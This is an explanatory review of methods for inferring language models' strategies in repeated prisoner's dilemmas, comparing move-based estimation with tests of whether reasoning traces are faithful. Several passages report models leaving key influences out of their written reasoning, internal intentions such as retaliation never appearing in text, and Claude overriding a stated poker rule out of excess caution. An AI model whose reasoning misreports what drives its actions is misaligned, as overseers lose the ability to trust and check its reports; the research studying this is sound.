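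Comparing models requires knowing the judge's error rates for each one. Suppose two models both state a TFT plan in 20 percent of their traces, and the judge detects 90 percent of those plans for both. The first model writes at length about its opponents, and the judge mistakes 20 percent of its other traces for TFT plans. The second model is terse, and the judge makes that mistake on only 5 percent of its other traces. The judge will report 34 percent for the first model and 22 percent for the second, a difference of 12 points between two models that state the plan equally often.

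## The view that only moves over many games show the strategy

People who strictly define a strategy as a rule over histories of play argue that the evidence for a strategy is what a player does across different histories, whatever it writes beforehand. This approach avoids coder error because nobody has to code the text. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, define even a model's "behavioural intention" as a decision rule that maps past play to the next move. Their definition does not include the model's own account of its play.

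Players can follow a rule without stating it, or state one and then not follow it, which supports this view. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found both in an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some against each other. When two people could chat before every round, none of their messages stated a TFT rule, yet TFT best described about 40 percent of the players. In the games against GPT-5.2 with the same amount of chat, players (counting both people and GPT-5.2) who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where their partner then defected. Threats to an opponent may be bluffs, though, and a model has less obvious reason to bluff in a private rationale, so the gap between text and play could be smaller there.

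The two views also differ on how to interpret Cooper and Kagel's student teams, whose improvised returns to cooperation looked like TFT in their moves but not in their chats. Someone who relies on moves can reply that a team is playing TFT if it returns to cooperation whenever its opponent does, whether or not it planned to. But that claim covers histories the team hasn't met yet, in which a team that improvises may act differently, so only more games can show whether it holds.

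### Conditional cooperation rates

The simplest method uses conditional cooperation rates, the figures behind Payne and Alloui-Cros's fingerprints. In the six-round example, the model cooperated all three times after mutual cooperation (rounds 2, 3 and 6). It defected the one time its opponent had just exploited it (round 4) and cooperated the one time it had just exploited its opponent (round 5). No round followed mutual defection, so the example gives no rate for that case.

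An empty cell means the player had no chances to cooperate, whereas a zero means it had chances and took none of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures for GPT-4o mini in their 75 percent tournament have empty cells after DC and DD, so they don't show whether the model would have resumed cooperation after punishing someone.

Playing more games may not show how a player responds to every outcome. A player that always cooperates (ALLC) will never reach an outcome in which it has just defected, however many games it plays. An opponent scripted to defect in certain rounds will show how a cooperative player responds to being exploited. To learn what the player does after its own defection, the experimenter may have to present that history in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did.

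### Reciprocity in 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) calculated conditional rates for 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and ten that Affonso classes as cooperation games. The main prisoner's dilemma had the standard payoffs and lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated that number. Random letters such as J and F stood for the two options, so a model couldn't favor the word "cooperate". Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, themselves and scripted programs. Nine stronger models played only the scripted programs, with one trial per pairing in each game.

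For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and how often after its opponent had defected, regardless of its own previous move. The paper calls the second rate forgiveness, which here means immediate forgiveness. These are the figures for ten of the models:

| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
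| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | Unconditional defector |
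| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

The main text describes four archetypes: strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and a single anti-reciprocator. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators. A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 percent after defection. For a grudge-holder, the rate after defection must be below 3 percent. Affonso considers strict reciprocators close to TFT and grudge-holders consistent with GRIM. But TFT also never cooperates right after a defection, so a near-zero rate fits both strategies.

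By these thresholds, GPT-4.1 should be labeled a "grudge-holder", because it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which has that label. The stronger models also differ very little across the two groups. The published rates and counts imply that Claude Opus 4.6, labeled "close to tit-for-tat", cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections, while Gemini 3 Pro did so after about 5 of 181.

The two rates are still a better guide to a model's strategy than its overall cooperation rate, which depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8 percent. But Haiku's opponents had defected before half of its moves, compared with 28 percent for Opus. If Haiku had kept its two rates but faced the same mix of histories as Opus, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time after the first round instead of 37 percent, closing almost half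 of the gap between the two models. This correction is rough, because a player's own defections provoke some of its opponents' defections.

Leaving out the model's own last move also makes it harder to tell which strategy produced a pattern. WSLS can produce Llama's pattern of cooperating more after defection, which Affonso says matches no known heuristic. A WSLS player that opens with a defection keeps defecting against a constant cooperator, because that earns 5 points a round, and cooperates every other round against a constant defector. Reverse tit-for-tat, one of Affonso's own scripted opponents, also produces the pattern, because it does the opposite of whatever its opponent did last. The four rates that Payne and Alloui-Cros used would help to distinguish these two rules, since they separate CC from DC and CD from DD.

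The announced ending also lowers some of the rates. A model that plays TFT perfectly but defects in round ten can return cooperation at most about 89 percent of the time, because it can respond to an earlier move in only nine rounds and defects in one of them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds, so part of its lower rate is a response to the ending rather than weaker reciprocity.

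Affonso also pooled all ten cooperation games. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games in which players contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, and a game in which players choose whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. To pool them, a researcher has to decide which choices in the public goods and bar games count as cooperation. A model that reciprocates in the prisoner's dilemma and contributes nothing to public goods would get a middling cooperation rate that doesn't describe its play in either type of game.

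### Words as support for labels drawn from moves

Affonso labeled the strategies from the moves, then looked to the traces for support. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, when nobody can punish a defection, and the Claude models that did this still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso takes this as consistent with these models treating cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction. The Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round nine and switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. Affonso takes this as support for the idea that they build up a cooperative reputation and then exploit it.

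The counts do differ between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano used "optimal" 3.1 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.2 times for Claude.

This is weak support for a strategy label. The traces are the visible replies in which the models also gave their choice, so a model that defects in round ten will naturally write "defect" there, and counting that word partly counts the move again. It is also unclear how Affonso measured some of the change, since "reputation" is not on the paper's list of 24 counted terms.

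A broader comparison of the traces found little overall pattern. Affonso converted 41,520 traces into numerical profiles of their vocabulary, averaged the profiles for each model, and asked whether models from the same company wrote alike. The measure was a silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance from its own company's other models and *b* its average distance from everyone else's, the score is

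*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*).

A model twice as far from other companies' models as from its siblings scores 0.5, and a model equally far from both scores 0. The overall score was 0.001, so company membership explained almost nothing about the vocabulary. But Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged −0.60, meaning OpenAI's models were closer to other companies' models than to one another.

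The near-zero score fits the view that traces are a poor guide to strategy, but doesn't test it. Affonso grouped the models by company, not by archetype, so the score can't show whether models with the same pattern of moves write similar traces. The method also compares only vocabulary, so it treats "I will punish him" and "I will not punish him" as nearly the same.

### Strategy frequency estimation

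Suppose a model cooperates half the time after its opponent exploits it. It might play a very generous GTFT (*g* = 0.5) in every episode, or TFT in half of its episodes and ALLC in the other half. Both produce the same pooled rate, so telling them apart requires analyzing each episode as a whole.

SFEM does this. Anwar and Georgalos credit the method to Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, who studied how people's cooperation changes with experience, and to Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012). The researcher begins with a list of candidate strategies and works out which move each one prescribes in every round, given what both players had actually done up to then. The method assumes that a player follows one strategy but slips with a fixed probability *e* in each round. If the player's moves match a strategy in *m* of an episode's *n* rounds,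 the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

*L* = (1 − *e*)^*m* × *e*^(*n* − *m*).

In the six-round example, the model played C C C D C C. With an error rate of 10 percent, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Prescribed moves | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C C D C C | 6 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |
| ALLC | C C C C C C | 5 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 |
| WSLS | C C C D D C | 5 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 |
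| GRIM | C C C D D D | 4 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066 |
| ALLD | D D D D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000009 |

Each mismatch divides a strategy's likelihood by nine. If all five candidates were equally probable beforehand, TFT would now be 81 percent probable, ALLC and WSLS 9 percent each, and GRIM 1 percent. GTFT isn't in the table because it prescribes a probability, not a move, after a defection. With *g* at 10 percent, GTFT's likelihood is 0.484, so these six rounds hardly distinguish it from TFT.

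GRIM has two mismatches because it should still be defecting in round 6. A version that looks back only one round would cooperate in round 6 because both players cooperated in round 5, and its likelihood would be 0.059. The two versions play identically if the player never makes a mistake. SFEM assumes that players do make mistakes, so the researcher has to choose between the two versions.

A single episode can't reveal a mixture. The best-fitting strategy takes the whole share, and if it fits perfectly, the estimated error rate is zero. With many episodes, the method gives each strategy a share and looks for the shares and the error rate that make all the observed moves most probable together. For two candidates with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the quantity to maximize is the sum, over all episodes, of

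ln(*p* × *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *L*₂).

Suppose the model plays ten episodes against an opponent that defects only in round 3. In eight of them it plays C C C D C C, as before, and in the other two it cooperates throughout. TFT fits the eight perfectly and misses one move in each of the two, while ALLC does the reverse. If the error rate stays at 10 percent, the best estimate is 87.5 percent TFT and 12.5 percent ALLC, not 80 and 20, because a TFT player that fails to defect in round 4 by mistake would also cooperate throughout. If the method also estimates the error rate, that estimate is zero and the split is 80 and 20.

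Anwar and Georgalos fit one strategy to each person's seven games. A language model that starts every episode afresh could follow a different rule each time, so a single episode may be a better unit of analysis.

Researchers began using SFEM on language models soon after those models could play such games. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) scored each classic strategy from 0 to 1 on each game history, then averaged each strategy's scores over all histories. A score measures how well a strategy fits the moves, not its share of a mixture, so the scores don't have to add up to 1 and several strategies can score highly on the same moves.

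Anwar and Georgalos applied the mixture version to GPT-5.2's moves in games against people. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. Some people could chat with the model before the first round, some before every round, and some not at all. The candidate strategies included T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds and then cooperates again.

| GPT-5.2's estimated strategy | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
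|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| GRIM | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| ALLC | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| WSLS | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| T2 | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Error rate | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes in the shares to the histories that GPT-5.2 encountered. They reject the face-value interpretation that one conversation made the model much less willing to resume cooperation. People defected far less when they could chat, and TFT, GRIM and ALLC prescribe different moves only after someone has defected. Such rounds made up 46.5 percent of the games without chat and about 16 percent of the games with it. Anwar and Georgalos therefore treat the shares as a description of the play they observed.

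An error rate of 50 percent would mean that the strategies predict moves no better than a coin toss. The human players' error rates were between 9 and 17 percent, so GPT-5.2's moves fit some strategy on the list much more closely than the human players' moves did.

### Classifiers trained on simulated play

A third method is to train a program to recognize each strategy. Huynh and colleagues simulated games by ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS players, some without errors and some in which 5 percent of moves were slips. They trained several classifiers to name the strategy behind a sequence of moves. The best, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time), named the right strategy about 94 percent of the time on the games with slips.

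They then applied it to ten-round games that language models played against each other in FAIRGAME, a program for running such experiments. The classifier gives each player a probability for each of the four strategies. Huynh and colleagues kept only games in which one strategy had a probability above 0.9 for each player, and set the rest aside as possible mixed or new strategies. GPT-4o's most common label was WSLS, at 34.1 percent, followed by ALLC at 26.4 percent. Llama 3.1 405B's most common label was also WSLS, at 46.5 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was ALLC, at 31.7 percent.

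These percentages are not shares of games, because one game can count toward several strategies. The classifier can name only one strategy, so the researchers added rules that assign every label that fits. When both players cooperate throughout, they fit ALLC, TFT and WSLS, and the game adds to all three totals. FAIRGAME's default prompts also include an instruction for each player to be cooperative or selfish, so the models' play was not entirely their own choice.

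The way the researchers assign labels may greatly affect the conclusions. In the main text, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts led to the most unconditional defection, while English prompts favored WSLS. In the appendix, unconditional defection was most common in English and unconditional cooperation was most common in Vietnamese. According to the main text, the appendix uses the classifier's labels without the added rules. If that explains the difference, the labeling method alone reversed the finding about Vietnamese.

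The confidence cut-off gives less protection than it seems to, because a probability above 0.9 means only that one of the four strategies fits much better than the other three. That can happen when the true strategy is a fifth. If a GRIM player's opponent defects only in round 3 of ten, the GRIM player cooperates three times and then defects seven times. WSLS would do the same, since each of those defections earns 5 points. ALLD, the next best fit, misses three moves. With a 5 percent error rate and equal starting probabilities, even a perfect classifier would give WSLS more than 99.9 percent.

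This may have happened with GPT-4o, which matched GRIM exactly in Pal and colleagues' tests. GRIM was not among the four strategies in Huynh and colleagues' training data, and they most often labeled GPT-4o as WSLS. The payoffs and prompts also differed, so both results could be right.

### Dependence on the candidate list

The main objection to this approach is that the answer depends on which strategies the researcher includes. If the true rule is missing, SFEM and the classifiers assign its moves to the closest candidate. In the six-round example, adding Pal and colleagues' Forgiver, which fits the moves as well as TFT does, cuts TFT's probability from 81 to 45 percent.

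Researchers usually reply that past experiments show which strategies belong on the list. Experiments with people repeatedly find that a handful of simple rules describe most players, and people who choose from a menu of strategies tend to pick those same rules. Anwar and Georgalos cite such evidence to justify using six candidate strategies, where an earlier study used 24. They add that a long list is risky with short games, because there are too few moves to estimate the share of players using each strategy.

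That reply is less convincing for language models, since the experience comes from people. Anwar and Georgalos themselves mention a study by Kasberger and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms sustained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, partly through a win-shift, lose-shift rule that people hardly ever use. A list of strategies drawn only from human play could have left that rule out.

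Researchers can also use the data to choose between lists. Anwar and Georgalos tried several combinations, including some with a random player and a version of TFT that opens with a defection, and reported the one that did best on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a list for fitting the moves and penalizes it for each extra strategy. If each move counts as one observation, then with 1,620 moves an additional strategy has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.7 to improve the list's score. This discourages adding unnecessary strategies, but the criterion can compare only the lists researchers have tried. A high estimated error rate suggests that a strategy is missing, although a missing strategy that resembles a listed one will barely raise it.

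A more thorough approach is to infer strategies without a predefined list. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 188 people play 100 rounds, either with one partner or with a new partner every round. They grouped the players first by the outcomes they had experienced and then by how they responded to each outcome. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each group. In this model, a player moves between a few unseen states, each with its own probability of cooperating after each outcome. Among players who kept the same partner, the analysis found behavior resembling ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, although the researchers had specified none of these in advance.

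This is good evidence that the usual candidate strategies are not just theorists' inventions, at least for people. The method still assumes that a strategy can be described as a set of responses to the previous round, so it would struggle with a rule such as "forgive the first two defections", which requires counting. It also needs long games. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that people were mostly still learning how to play in the first 25 rounds, whereas the FAIRGAME episodes lasted only ten. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this and plan games of more than 100 rounds. They also plan to group the models' written reasoning together with their moves, although the method was designed to work without that reasoning.

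## The view that a trace must be tested before it counts

When a model writes "they defected, so I will defect" and then defects, most readers take the sentence as the reason for the move. That is a causal claim, and people who hold the third view want it tested by changing the sentence and seeing whether the move changes. If an experimenter replaces the sentence with a promise to forgive and the model still defects, the original sentence probably had little to do with the defection. If the model cooperates instead, the text has some influence on the move.

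The prompt could explain Payne and Alloui-Cros's correlations. Editing only the trace rules out that explanation for a change in the move, because the prompt stays the same.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the considerations that produced the move. Editing a trace tests only whether its text influences the move. A trace can influence the move and still omit the main consideration, such as a habit of choosing whichever option comes first.

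### Earlier tests of faithfulness

Researchers first tested this on exam-style questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints at a particular answer to the questions. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the hints shifted the models' answers considerably, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

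In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning in several ways instead of changing the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with its full reasoning and with none differed more than 60 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent on easy school science questions. The model hardly needed written reasoning for those science questions, since it got 96 percent of them right with or without it.

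Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks, though *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this pattern came from a single family of models. Choosing between C and D after a short history may be more like the easy science questions than the algebra. If so, a capable model could often choose its move without the written reasoning.

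In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the work on hints to models with a built-in reasoning phase. They again found that the models could leave important influences unmentioned. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that such models mention hints more often than older ones, but warns that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms.

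A model's omissions may also follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged about 95 percent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. A coder who counted mentions would have concluded that helpful hints hardly mattered.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

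In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop calling the text in a model's reasoning trace "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens" (tokens are the units of text a model generates). They argue that because developers mostly reward a reasoning model for correct final answers and ignore how it reached them, the model can learn to produce text that improves its answers even if that text is not a sound argument or means nothing to a human reader.

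Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from small models trained on mazes, each paired with the steps that A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, took to solve it. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program can check every step a model writes. Whether the steps were correct was only loosely related to whether the final path was correct. Other models, trained on mazes paired with the steps for a different maze, did as well as the first models or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. The researchers suspect that the models depend more on a consistent pattern in the text than on its meaning.

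Several of the same researchers found something similar in arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantity in a step, which a person skimming the text could easily miss.

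Models trained on swapped traces answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly, but only about 17 percent of the hardest ones, where always answering zero would score about 15 percent. Models trained on correct traces answered 58 percent of the hardest problems correctly, so the content of the training traces did matter on difficult problems.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from a game on a three-by-three board. The board had one O and six empty squares, but the model wrote in its trace that there were two Os and one empty square, then played the best available move. It is hard to see how that description could have guided the choice. More generally, good performance does not show that the stated reasoning produced it. *RFEval* (2026) compared accuracy with a measure of how far the stated reasoning governed the answer, across many models and tasks, and found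 a correlation of 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero.

None of this shows that a model's rationales in a prisoner's dilemma have no effect on its moves. Whether a trace is valid is a separate question from whether it produced the answer, and Puduppully and colleagues say they measured only validity. If a model miscalculates the expected length of a game and defects because of the error, its trace is invalid but still explains its move. The experiments with swapped working show what small models can learn from strange training data, which doesn't establish what a commercial model does when it writes "tit-for-tat".

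Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning, but think this may be accidental, so users can't rely on it. They don't object to research on how the text helps the model itself. Their position is therefore a good reason to require a test, but it doesn't settle whether any particular trace would pass.

### How the tests work

At the start of round 5 in the six-round example, the model has just punished the opponent's defection, and the opponent has cooperated again. The new trace might read, "I am using tit-for-tat. They cooperated last round. So I will cooperate."

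The simplest test is to cut the trace short. The experimenter supplies the history and only the first sentence, closes the reasoning and makes the model choose at once. Repeating this with no sentences, then one, then two shows where the choice settles. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the effect of everything from sentence *i* onward:

effect = ln P(move | prompt, whole trace) − ln P(move | prompt, sentences before *i*).

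If the model cooperates with probability 0.9 after the whole trace and 0.85 without it, the trace's effect is ln(0.9/0.85), or about 0.06. If the probability without the trace is only 0.2, the effect is about 1.5.

A trace that has little effect on the model's moves may still be accurate. The model might have settled on tit-for-tat while processing the prompt and then correctly reported that in the trace. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about text written after a decision, and add that text can misdescribe a decision even when it influenced that decision.

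Deleting one sentence and keeping the rest is more specific, but the remaining sentences may carry the same information. If the experimenter deletes "I am using tit-for-tat" and leaves "So I will cooperate", the model only has to copy its decision. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem in a two-player game. The researchers always removed the paragraphs with the final decision, so the model had to decide again. In the strongest version, they also removed everything about the chosen move, then restored the paragraphs on the model's own moves, followed by those on the opponent's replies. They discarded any edit that removed more than 85 percent of the trace.

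*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows that the rest of a trace can preserve much of a model's original behavior after one part is edited. The researchers edited what two Qwen models had written about whether a computer file was locked. Capitalizing the lock words, a control that didn't change the meaning, had almost no effect. Changing the meaning made the command to move the file more probable, but the effect was only 28 percent as large as that of swapping the entire reasoning in one model, and 23 percent as large in the other. The models could still rely on conclusions elsewhere in the trace.

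Replacing the stated plan and letting the model continue tests a strategy more directly. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the general procedure, which is to replace one step with a step that contradicts it, discard everything after it, and have the model write the rest again. Here the experimenter would change "tit-for-tat" to "grim trigger" in round 5, where grim trigger calls for defection and tit-for-tat calls for cooperation. The same edit in round 4 would be useless because both strategies call for defection there.

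The model may write a different continuation each time, so the experimenter needs to sample many. Suppose it defects in 70 of 100 continuations after the edit. For another 100, as a control, the experimenter instead replaces "tit-for-tat" with "a strategy of copying their last move", which means the same thing, and the model defects in 4. The difference of 66 percentage points is the effect of changing the plan. Without the control, the experimenter couldn't tell how many of the 70 defections came from the model's reaction to any unfamiliar sentence in its own text. The result would show that the model follows a plan it finds in its trace, but not where the original plan came from.

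Models can be very easy to redirect in this way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about moves on a grid at 240 points, inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move, and then made it choose. Excluding cases where the model was going to switch to that move anyway, the inserted sentence changed its choice every time when its probability for the final move had been below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. This shows that the trace affects the model's choice, but because the inserted sentence named the move outright, it is weaker evidence about whether naming a strategy such as tit-for-tat would change the model's play.

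Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token. They can train a probe, usually a simple statistical model, to predict something such as the opponent's type from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's move changes.

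### Beliefs and moves in 250 prisoner's dilemmas

Lead author Chaipat Tirapongprasert of Columbia University, with Das and Dube, combined several of these methods in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose raw text and activations can be inspected. The model played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM, and a random player that cooperated half the time.

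The games used the standard payoffs. Each lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave the chance of another round as 70 percent and included at most the last ten rounds. It did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

After every sentence of a trace, the researchers stopped the model and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types the opponent was, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after the whole trace. The best move is the one that would earn the most against the opponent's true strategy.

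| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.7% | 87.8% | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| ALLD | 90.6% | 96.0% | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| GRIM | 9.7% | 20.7% | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| TFT | 49.3% | 51.4% | 0.713 | 0.352 |

The text clearly affected the choice, since the model would often have played differently without it. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite for easy science questions.

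Reasoning improved play against every opponent except TFT, where it halved the probability of the best move. The table suggests a general shift toward defection rather than a special difficulty with reciprocators. Before reasoning, the probability of defecting was between 0.27 and 0.34 against ALLC, ALLD, TFT and the random player. After reasoning, it was 0.65 against TFT and between 0.83 and 0.94 against the other three. TFT is the only one of the four against which defection is the wrong move.

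Defecting against TFT is a mistake, but the number of points it loses depends on the previous moves. With a 70 percent chance of another round, cooperating with TFT throughout earns 3/0.3 = 10 points on average. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − 0.7²), or about 9.8, so an occasional defection loses little. But once both players are defecting, continuing to defect earns only about 3.3 points, while cooperating once to restore cooperation earns 0.7 × 10 = 7. As mutual defections built up in the record, the model mistook TFT for ALLD more often and kept defecting. The mistake is understandable, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent.

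The figure for GRIM overstates how well the model plays. Once the model has defected, defecting is the best reply to GRIM for the rest of the game, so a model that ruins cooperation early and keeps defecting will score well on this measure in nearly every round.

Das and Dube found that changes in the belief about the opponent tended to come before changes in the intended move. For every opponent, shifts in belief predicted later shifts in the move better than the reverse, and the gap was largest against ALLC and ALLD, the easiest opponents to identify. The move settled at a median of 98 percent of the way through the trace. The belief settled earlier, at a median of 29 percent against ALLD, 40 percent against ALLC and 88 percent against TFT.

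This is evidence against the idea that the model decides first and writes its reasons afterwards. It doesn't show that the belief causes the move, because one answer can come before the other when both depend on the same review of the history. The 98 percent figure may also exaggerate how long the move stayed undecided. In one ALLC game, the model identified its opponent around the middle of the trace, and about five sentences later the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high. If settling means reaching a final value, small fluctuations near the end would make the move appear to settle later without changing it.

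In 94.6 percent of the TFT rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had given the right answer earlier. In one of these rounds, the model was confident that it faced TFT until it reread its own defection from round 3, rejected the idea and began to favor defecting. A coder who assigned a belief from the first mention of "Tit-for-Tat" in that trace would get the model's final answer wrong. The high percentage is less surprising, though, because the model answered TFT about half the time in those games before it had reasoned at all, and it then had many more chances to give that answer over dozens of further questions.

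The researchers also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the model's word-by-word predictions for the rest of the trace. They counted two sentences as linked when the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. The links showed that the model reviewed the history, formed a guess about the opponent and then calculated payoffs. But the researchers kept the later sentences as originally written and measured the change in predicted words rather than in the final move, so the test doesn't show which sentences the model needed in order to defect.

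The last method was an activation readout called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal state is disposing it to produce. In round 17 of a TFT game, "exploit" appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Across all the games, the researchers looked for seven families of words and recorded how often a family surfaced in the readout but never in that round's text:

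| Word family | Surfaced but never written |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability ("sucker", "naive") | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | 73.9% |
| Punishment and retaliation | 70.6% |
| Permanence ("forever") | 68.3% |
| Doubt and confusion | 47.4% |
| Risk and betrayal | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity and forgiveness | 2.4% |

The last row is reassuring for someone who wants to identify reciprocal play from text, since the model nearly always wrote about reciprocity when the readout contained it. The punishment row is less reassuring, because the model could plan to retaliate without writing it. Both rows need some caution because the readout listed the 20 leading candidate words at every position in a long trace, so a word could appear there without affecting the decision. The model could also have expressed the same idea in other words.

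Das and Dube suggest altering the activations to see whether the moves change, but they did not do so. They studied one mid-sized model, and their questions were about the opponent's strategy and the model's next move, not the model's own strategy. The same method could test the model's own strategy. After each sentence of the trace, an experimenter could ask what the model would do if the opponent defected in the next round, and what it would do if the opponent then cooperated again.

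### Stated decisions and stated reasons in poker

"The model does what it writes" can mean that the move matches the decision at the end of the trace, or that the decision follows from the reasons before it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured these separately in Texas Hold'em, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The models wrote their decision, such as "call" or "raise", on a labeled line and then gave the action in a fixed format.

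The decision and the action conflicted in only 0.7 percent of cases for Claude, 1.8 percent for Gemini and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek. When Wang instead used a script to find the decision in the free text, the apparent conflict rate rose to 26.4 percent for Claude and 22.0 percent for Gemini. The models had considered several actions in passing, and the script often picked the wrong one, a weakness that keyword counts of game traces share.

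To check the models' reasons, Wang had them write out their estimated chance of winning the hand (equity), the share of the pot that a call would cost (pot odds), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one case, Claude put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and restated the rule, which required a raise, but it called because its hand was only of "marginal strength".

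Claude's choices differed from a computed reference in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Wang could trace 653 of these errors to a cause. In 37.8 percent of those 653, Claude's estimate of its equity was far off, and 28.8 percent were close calls. In the other 33.4 percent, or 218 decisions, Claude had reasonable numbers and the right rule but made a decision that didn't follow from them. DeepSeek made that kind of mistake in only 8.4 percent of its traceable errors.

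Of Claude's 218 misapplications, 99.5 percent were too cautious, which Wang interprets as a sign of a bias toward hedging. Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, which supports that interpretation.

However, the rule may account for part of the pattern. When a player can stay in the hand for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule is to raise with any equity above 5 percent. Any departure from an instruction to raise is necessarily more cautious. The rule also came from the prompt, so Claude was overriding a rule it had copied rather than devised.

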